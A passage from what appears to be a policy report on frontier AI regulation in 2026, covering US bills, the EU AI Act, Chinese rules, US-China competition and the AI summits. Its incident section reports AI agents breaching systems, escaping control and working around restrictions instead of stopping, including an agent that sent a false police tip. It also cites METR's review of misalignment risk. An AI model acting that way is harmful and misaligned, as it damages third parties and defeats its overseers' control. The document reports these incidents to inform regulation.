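The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. The licensed verifier also judges whether the framework is good enough, which California's SB 53 leaves to the developer. Under the verifier bill, a developer passes if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could therefore justify a considerable chance of disaster by predicting enormous benefits, as executives tend to do.

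The licensed verifiers are a limited version of the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark proposed, and they carry the same risk that companies will choose a lenient verifier. The bill's main protection is to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. But the bill also shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be careful.

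The strongest power belongs to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. During that time the developer could ask the department for a hearing, but courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds. The secretary could then issue a 90-day final order, which a court could review, and renew it with new findings as often as necessary. Violators would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violators would face up to ten years in prison.

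Supporters of light regulation might like a less noticed clause that would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any other restriction on those grounds. That answers Thierer and Chilson's complaint about ad hoc intervention after the June takedown, although a president could still act against a model by giving a different reason.

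The bill deals poorly with thresholds that become outdated. Officials must review the compute threshold at least every two years, but they can only raise it. If developers become able to train dangerous models using less compute than the threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models. The heavier duties also wouldn't apply to a start-up that had spent billions of dollars on training but sold almost nothing.

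As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws only on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and only where they concern catastrophic risk. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office later credited this narrowing with winning over Public Knowledge, a consumer group. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office published the sponsors' argument for a single standard, in which Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, warned against a "fifty-state patchwork". But the narrower version might have been worse for a state that cares mainly about frontier safety, because those three subjects make up almost all of SB 53 and the new preemption had no expiry date.

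ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The bill would let members of the public, presumably including employees, confidentially report a safety incident. But the July text omits the June draft's section protecting staff and contractors from retaliation, which included double back pay for anyone wrongly dismissed.

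### From preemption to stronger state laws

Senate leaders were meanwhile negotiating their own plan. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people close to the talks. Under the plan, developers would owe a duty of care, which would require them to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing products. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The plan would also override state laws.

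The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They disagreed about who should run the safety tests. A duty of care depends heavily on this, because without agreed tests a court would have to decide, after a disaster, what a careful developer should have done. No text had appeared by mid-September, and the talks later stalled.

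On September 16, a coalition that included ARI, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders to ask for government safety standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal law that would let states set stricter rules (ARI, 2026). The summer's break-ins had made these demands easier to defend.

By December they had become the starting point in Congress. On November 19 three House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published a plan for AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). About two weeks later the plan had become a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues count it among three serious frontier bills, with a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California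 Democrat. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Power over a model | State laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Audits and fines | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
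| FRONTIER Act, as introduced (July) | Emergency suspension for 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Overrides laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | In House committees since July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*; Trahan has revised it to keep stronger state laws |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | Government can block a release; company can go to court | Overrides state laws | Stalled, and not among the three bills that Hashim and colleagues count |
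| SAFE AI Act (November outline) | Regulator can block dangerous models | Keeps stronger laws | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Approval needed before release | Keeps stronger laws | Introduced in the Senate |

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Still, in six months the leading House proposal went from a three-year ban on state laws about model development to a federal minimum that states may exceed. The bipartisan proposals differ more over who should decide to stop a model, and on what evidence, than over whether officials should have that power.

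### Do companies keep their promises?

US federal policy has relied on voluntary commitments since before Trump returned to office. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what their systems could do. By July 2024, 16 companies had signed on.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues checked what the signatories had done. They broke each promise into specific practices, searched for public evidence of each one and gave every company a percentage score. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

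The researchers scored only what companies had made public, so a company with excellent security would get a zero if it had published nothing about it. Silence is also easier to excuse on security than on any other subject, because a detailed description could help a thief. The study does show that most of the companies gave the public no way to tell whether they had kept their promise to the president, though not that 11 of them left their weights unprotected. In a system that depends on reputation for enforcement, keeping the public uninformed is nearly as serious a fault as poor security.

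The scores also varied widely, even though all 16 companies had signed the same text and none faced a penalty for ignoring it. A voluntary commitment probably works best on companies that would have behaved well anyway or that face the most public attention.

Outside review can reveal more than public documents do, if a company allows it. Anthropic published a report claiming that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR examined that claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with access to some material that Anthropic withheld from the public. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards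 and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

After seeing the withheld examples, METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring than it had based on the public evidence. A reader who relied on the published version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, even though Anthropic had said what it believed to be true and let an outsider check.

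METR's review is a point in favour of voluntary review, since no law made Anthropic admit METR and the result was unflattering. But Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish, and a developer that expected a worse verdict could have declined, which is a reason to want more than voluntary review. The review's conclusion will also soon be out of date. If a model is safe mainly because it lacks ability, the company needs a new safety argument each time it trains a more capable model.

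### How the 2026 incidents came to light

OpenAI took five days to say publicly that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were its own. Other victims of escaped or misdirected models that summer waited much longer.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

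In July a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system had marked it as spam, so it seems to have done no harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) later described a wider pattern of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

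The companies have published a good deal about these events. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by mid-October OpenAI had described 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. These disclosures suggest that OpenAI was not trying to hide everything, but they came late. Someone who learns in September about a breach in June has lost three months in which to look for stolen data or fix the vulnerability.

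Binding rules would have fixed only part of this. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report "loss of control" of a frontier model even if nobody was hurt, which would cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack that were not reportable under SB 53. But the 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has happened. If a company's monitoring misses the incident for two months, as in Philadelphia, the period starts two months late. A small model such as Haiku might also fall below the compute threshold, in which case its developer would never have to report the model's actions.

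The Australian case shows a different gap in the act, which has no provision for telling a foreign government that an American model has broken into its systems. Reports would go to the US Commerce Department and to any state attorney general who asked for them. Breach-notification laws don't help much, because they usually place the duty to report on the organisation that held the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. To protect victims, legislators would also need to require developers to monitor their own agents closely enough to notice intrusions, and to warn whoever was affected as well as the regulator.

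### Europe's binding rules

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does much of what the American bills propose. Since August 2, 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

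Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU. They must also protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

A developer whose model passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, but can argue that the model is not dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law. The EU's rule is therefore more adaptable than SB 53, where only legislators can change the threshold, or the FRONTIER Act, where officials can raise it but not lower it.

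A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into detailed steps. Its safety chapter asks developers to write a safety framework, report to the Commission's AI Office on each model before release, and in most cases bring in outside evaluators. It also sets deadlines for a first report on an incident, which range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, to 15 days for some other harms.

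Companies must obey the act, but they can choose whether to sign the code. Signatories can point to the code as evidence that they comply, while other companies have to show the Commission in some other way that they do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed. Meta refused, saying that the code went further than the law, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

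The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The same company would pay at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53 and $365 million for a year-long violation of the FRONTIER Act.

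The European rules are strict in that officials can stop a model, but developers don't need permission to release one. American companies had voluntarily promised to do much of the day-to-day work the rules require, such as writing frameworks and testing for dangerous abilities. The legal consequences differ when a company fails to do that work.

The act may also be weakest against incidents like the summer's, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Signatories to the code are expected to manage risks throughout a model's life, and a developer that already sells a related version in Europe may find it hard to claim the exemption. But a company whose unreleased model had broken out of a test could still argue that the exemption applied.

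### Enforcement, delays and costs in Europe

The Commission appears to have imposed no fines and ordered no recalls under the rules for general-purpose models in the first four months. This doesn't show whether it is a strict regulator or a timid one, because these cases are slow. It opened proceedings against the social network X under another new law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023, and imposed its first fine two years later.

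European authorities have acted faster against AI under older or more general laws. In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT in the country for about a month on privacy grounds. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into sexualised images generated by Grok, xAI's chatbot. American supporters of light regulation often say that existing law can deal with AI's harms, and some of the best evidence for that comes from Europe. However, these cases concern privacy and offensive images, and neither privacy law nor the Digital Services Act gives officials a natural way to deal with a model that helps someone make a virus.

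Other parts of the AI Act have been delayed. Its most extensive duties, which cover "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to delay the duties until December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

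This is the kind of problem Ohlhausen described. Legislators set a date for detailed rules before anyone knew how to write the standards, and companies that prepared early spent money to meet a deadline that was later postponed. But the EU corrected the mistake before the duties took effect. It also kept the original timetable for general-purpose models, so the delay is weak evidence against regulating frontier developers.

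Estimates of what the act has cost are mostly guesswork. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda and colleagues, 2021), written for the Commission, estimated that a high-risk system costing €170,000 would need about €29,000 a year in compliance work, or roughly 17%. People have widely quoted the percentage as the act's burden on European AI. But the study made this forecast three years before the act became law, assumed that a company was not already doing any of the required work, and covered only high-risk uses, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of testing a frontier model.

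Regulation may also keep products from reaching Europeans, the kind of unseen effect Bastiat argued we should look for. In 2024 Apple held back some AI features from European iPhones, and Meta withheld a model that could process images. Apple blamed EU competition law. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, though its dispute with regulators was largely about training on personal data. Both companies made these decisions before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. The cases suggest that regulation can deprive Europeans of products, but blaming the AI Act would require separating its effects from those of several other laws.

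The direct expense of complying is probably small compared with what frontier developers spend on training, and small enough that most of them signed the code. A serious delay would cost them more. Nobody has published a good measurement of how long the European duties or the American reviews delay a release.

### What the record can't settle

Japan has gone further than the United States in writing light regulation into law. Its AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, sets up a national AI headquarters under the prime minister, asks companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets officials investigate harmful cases and give advice, but it has no penalties. This might work well in Japan, where companies often follow official guidance that has no legal force, but fail in countries where they don't. The law is also a poor test of how to govern frontier developers, because Japanese companies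 make few of the models it would need to restrain.

The American and European records are hard to compare because they involve the same companies. A developer that tests a model to satisfy the AI Office usually sells much the same model in Texas. Americans may therefore benefit from European duties, and European law may be responsible for good behaviour that is credited to voluntary commitments. California's SB 53 makes these effects harder to separate, because it has required safety frameworks from many of the same companies since January 2026.

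The break-ins of July 2026 took place while the EU's duties were formally in force, but weeks before the Commission could punish anyone for breaking them. They are fair evidence that a duty without enforcement did not prevent accidents, but they do not show that binding rules fail. The voluntary commitments did not prevent accidents either.

The number of incidents isn't a reliable measure of whether the policies worked either. Models became much more capable during 2026 and companies gave them more freedom to act, so incidents might have risen under any law. An effective reporting rule also makes more incidents public, so OpenAI, which has published 19 cases, is not necessarily more dangerous than a competitor that has published none.

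The absence of a catastrophe is even weaker evidence. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that light regulation allows one catastrophe every ten years, on average, or one every hundred. From Trump's return to office until December 2026 was about 23 months. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time would be:

- e^(−23/120) ≈ 0.83, if the rate is one every ten years
- e^(−23/1200) ≈ 0.98, if the rate is one every hundred years

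After 23 quiet months, the probability of the lower rate rises only from 50% to about 54%. Four quiet months of European enforcement would change it by less than one percentage point. These figures also assume that the risk stays constant, but METR thought Anthropic's models were safe because they were not yet capable enough to be dangerous, and that reason stops applying as the models improve.

Smaller events may provide more useful evidence. By the end of December, it should be clear whether developers have hired the auditors that the White House wants, which no statute requires them to do. California's first summary of incident reports is due in January 2027. When the Commission first evaluates a frontier model itself, its findings can be compared with the developer's earlier disclosures.

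## Would strict rules hand the lead to China?

American opponents of strict rules often worry less about the cost at home than about helping China. Their argument makes four claims:

- Strict rules slow American developers.
- Chinese developers carry no equal burden.
- The American lead would therefore shrink.
- A smaller lead would be dangerous.

Senior officials take this concern seriously. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", and ranked it above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But all four claims depend on degree. A rule that delays American companies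 by a week hardly matters if they are seven months ahead.

### Paperwork and delay

Paperwork costs little compared with training. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the chips and energy for GPT-4's training run cost about $40 million, and that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If that growth continued, a frontier run in 2026 would cost about $550 million (40 × 2.4³), excluding staff and failed experiments.

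Published estimates of compliance costs mostly concern much smaller systems. The European study that gave the figure of €29,000 a year for a high-risk system also estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up a quality management system, the procedures and records that show it controls its own work. The higher figure is less than 0.1% of the cost of a $550 million training run. Frontier developers would need far more skilled work, because they would have to test for dangerous abilities and pay outside auditors. Even if they paid 30 times as much, about €10 million, that would be around 2% of the cost of one training run.

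Delay can cost much more, depending on what the government delays. If officials hold back a finished model for 30 days, the developer loses a month of sales but can spend that month training the next model. A fixed review before every release also shrinks the public lead only once, because each model comes out a month late but the time between releases stays the same.

A rule that slows research itself does more damage, because the loss grows every year. If it slowed American progress by 10%, the United States would lose about 1.2 months of its lead a year, and a seven-month lead would be gone in under six years. Limits on training, or on using AI to design its successors, could have this effect. So the claim that rules slow American companies is weak for disclosure and audits, moderate for reviews before release, and strong for caps on development.

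### What China requires of its own companies

Chinese developers already need something close to a licence before they offer a chatbot to the public. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after the regulator approved it. That wait of more than five months compares with the 30 days or less that the US government requests for its voluntary reviews.

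According to a 2024 technical document, the assessment covers 31 kinds of risk, mostly politically or legally forbidden content, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial law. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers sampled must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse.

Since September 2025, Chinese services have also had to put a visible or audible label on much AI-generated content, and a second label in the file's metadata. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 1, 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Its article on AI sets out these aims but leaves detailed duties for developers to other rules.

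China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closest to the American debate about frontier AI. The second version, published in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the use of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends technical and organisational responses, but companies have no legal duty to adopt them.

These documents leave a large gap in the regulation of frontier models. The 2023 measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they would not stop a developer from training a very large model or using it internally. None of the documents sets a compute threshold or requires a company to show that a model cannot help someone make a virus. Chinese companies are still regulated, since the state can keep a chatbot off the market. But if the United States required licences for training,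 Chinese developers would face no equivalent published rule.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this measure, American companies built every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

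The gap varies so much partly because companies release models at irregular intervals. Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025 scored 145.3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 in March and OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so Qwen3 was three or four months behind. Later Chinese models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, did no better, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November. At the start of December, Qwen3's score was still China's best, and the gap had grown to more than seven months because o3 had beaten that score in April.

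An analyst can compare a Chinese model with the American model scoring just above or below it, or fit smooth curves to both countries' results. The blogger scaling01 prefers the curves in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The choice matters because the scores are uncertain, often by about three points in either direction. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so three points equals about two and a half months of progress.

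The estimates for 2026 disagree more. Epoch AI found in the spring that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had trailed closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since January. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best US and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October the state-owned China Daily gave a figure of around 3% and called it the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

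Such percentages can make a gap look smaller than it is. Stanford's comparisons have used ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. On a rating of about 1,500, 2.7% is 40 points, so the higher-rated model would win about 56% of votes. This advantage is modest, but voters mostly judge ordinary conversations, where the best models have little room to differ. For example, a model that can finish a week-long software project may not write a noticeably better email than one that can't.

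Tests of harder tasks show a wider gap. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, put China's best model 4 points behind the leader in January and 18 points behind on December 8, according to 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Between those dates the firm changed its test to give more weight to unpublished questions and complicated tasks for AI agents, which accounts for part of the increase. But the latest rise, from 12 points to 18 in just over a month, came from a burst of American releases. By then, all of the top ten models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

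The gap may be wider for some dangerous abilities. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American government study of hacking skill, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said the general lag could be as long as nine months. A reasonable estimate for December is therefore seven to nine months. This estimate covers only public models, and American companies have stronger ones they have not released.

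### If American developers slowed down

Legislators cannot tell from the current gap between American and Chinese models how much of the American lead a delay would erase. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people should ask instead how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built with domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through means that include smuggled chips, espionage and distillation from American models.

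If Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, slowing one would slow the other. Suppose the lead is L months, American developers stop for P months, and a share s of Chinese progress would stop with them. If both countries otherwise move at the same pace, the remaining lead is:

L − P(1 − s)

The table starts from a lead of seven months.

| American pause | Chinese progress unaffected (s = 0) | A quarter stops (s = 0.25) | Half stops (s = 0.5) |
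|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months | 6.25 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 4.75 months | 5.5 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 2.5 months | 4 months |

Nobody knows with any confidence how much a US pause would slow China's progress. In September, US federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports analysts' view that China's progress also came from greater efficiency. The slowdown would probably be small at the start of a pause, because Chinese developers could keep learning from American models that were already public.

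If American companies kept their best models private while testing them, Chinese developers would have to wait until release to copy them. America's lead in publicly available models would shrink during the review, but its lead in what its laboratories could build might even grow. Stricter action against distillation could have a similar effect without delaying releases.

So a long pause in development would shrink the lead, though perhaps by less than the length of the pause. A single three-month delay probably wouldn't eliminate it.

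### What a lead is good for

Bessent thinks the United States needs a lead in order to negotiate. In June he said that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", according to Seth. The remark does not appear in the prepared text of the speech, *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*, but he had said much the same in an interview from Beijing in May. In that interview, which CNBC (2026) published in full, he added that he did not think the two sides would be having the same discussions if China were far ahead.

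China had a different explanation. A foreign ministry spokesman said in May that the two countries should work together as the "two leading AI powers", which is flattering to China and leaves out which country is ahead. The Cold War only partly supports Bessent's view. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. The two countries signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. A country that is behind may want talks, but it also has a reason to delay any agreement that would keep it behind.

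A lead might also give American companies time to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) studies this with a mathematical model of teams racing to build a powerful AI. In a version with two teams, each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress is its capability minus s. The team with more progress wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability equal to that team's s.

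Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values the other team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. Suppose that the leader is ahead by Δ and both teams know it. To overtake, the trailing team would have to choose a safety level below s − Δ, so winning would be worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The trailing team therefore has no reason to race as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which means that the leader can safely choose:

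s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

For example, if being completely safe would set the leader back ten months, a seven-month lead counts as 0.7. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Lead | Rival's victory is as bad as disaster (e = 1) | Half as bad (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 30% | 0% |
| 4 months | 60% | 20% |
| 1 month | 90% | 80% |

The percentages are only illustrations, but the model supports two arguments usually made by opposing sides. A bigger lead makes caution easier, but hostility makes it harder, so in the model a seven-month lead between bitter rivals is more dangerous than a four-month lead between milder ones. According to Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, which, taken literally, puts e at about 1.

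The lead also makes people safer only if the leading country uses the extra time for safety work. A country that rushes to stay seven months ahead and never slows down to test anything gets no protection from those seven months. One company can't easily slow down for testing while its American rivals keep going, but all of them could if a law delayed them equally. The competition argument can therefore support strict rules, provided companies use the delay for tests that find real problems.

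None of this removes the fear that China would use a more capable model for attack or coercion. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks were concerned that the US lead was eroding. Their concern is strongest as an objection to a long pause by the United States alone, and weak as an objection to audits or a month of tests.

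### Strict controls on chips

The US government regulates the export of AI chips far more strictly than it regulates AI models. Exporters of certain chips need a licence, which officials can refuse. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has gradually extended these controls to limit China's access to computing power. A government that wants a lead without domestic rules has an obvious reason to use export controls, since they slow its rival instead of its own developers.

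The United States has also loosened this policy. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. By May, Reuters was reporting that the United States had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, though none had received any. Anyone who opposes delay at home because it would narrow the American lead has the same reason to oppose these sales. Nvidia usually replies that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

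Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting chips in other countries. On November 15, BIS (2026) announced a rule to close this route, and the rule took effect four days later. A supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already exceed that amount have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

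The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 of these chips. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, which makes it harder to train a model across several smaller sites.

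The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely routes for diversion. US-based companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, and the limit on remote access does not cover recommendation systems for online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). At the same time, BIS repealed most of a Biden-era rule that it had never enforced, including a control on exporting model weights.

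Congress is likely to go further through the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reported on December 4 in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to add three export-control bills to it. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The defence bill's text also restricts chipmaking equipment but exempts existing factories in China owned by foreign companies such as Samsung and SK, according to 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026).

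The controls seem to be partly working. Ahmed lists them, along with a crackdown on distillation, among the reasons Chinese developers may be falling behind. But they also give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips and train more efficiently, so the advantage may not last. If it lasts a few years, it gives the United States more room for strict rules at home.

China objects that the controls damage cooperation as well as trade. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it opposed using "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain. In July 2026 it denounced the chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). The November rule gave Chinese officials another reason for suspicion. The Treasury Department, whose secretary leads the AI talks with China, wrote the rule with the National Security Council. BIS announced it three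 days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen.

Even so, China agreed in September to set up the incident channel, after almost four years of chip controls. The controls have evidently not stopped it from talking about accidents, which it has its own reasons to fear. They would be a bigger obstacle to an agreement to limit development, because Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that such a deal was another way to keep their country behind.

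## What have the AI summits and the UN achieved?

The United States and China also discuss AI in larger meetings, where their allies and poorer countries can speak too. Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and the United Nations opened its own talks in July 2026. None of these meetings has produced a binding limit on frontier AI, but the first two summits created institutions that still operate.

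| Summit | Who signed the main government text | Most specific promise about frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Build a shared scientific understanding of the risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | Propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |
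| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the United States or Britain | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia | None |

### Bletchley Park

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park. The summit's main diplomatic success was getting the United States and China to sign the same text. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and models that act against their makers' intentions.

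They agreed to study these risks together and to write policies at home, but accepted that the policies might differ. They also said countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach. A government could therefore sign the declaration whether it preferred licences or no new law.

At the second day's session on testing, ten countries and the EU met the leading Western AI companies and agreed that governments should help to test models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China did not take part in the session. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to carry out the government testing.

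The institute had no legal power to make developers provide their models. Four major developers had agreed to let it test their systems before release, but by late April 2024 three had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit six months later. The ten countries that had attended the testing session at Bletchley signed a leaders' declaration with the EU, and a larger group of ministers signed a statement the next day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. Chinese officials joined the discussions in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but China signed neither text.

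The ministers made the most specific promise of any summit, which was to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Their two examples of severe risk were a model that gives a terrorist group meaningful help with a chemical or biological weapon, and a model that can escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

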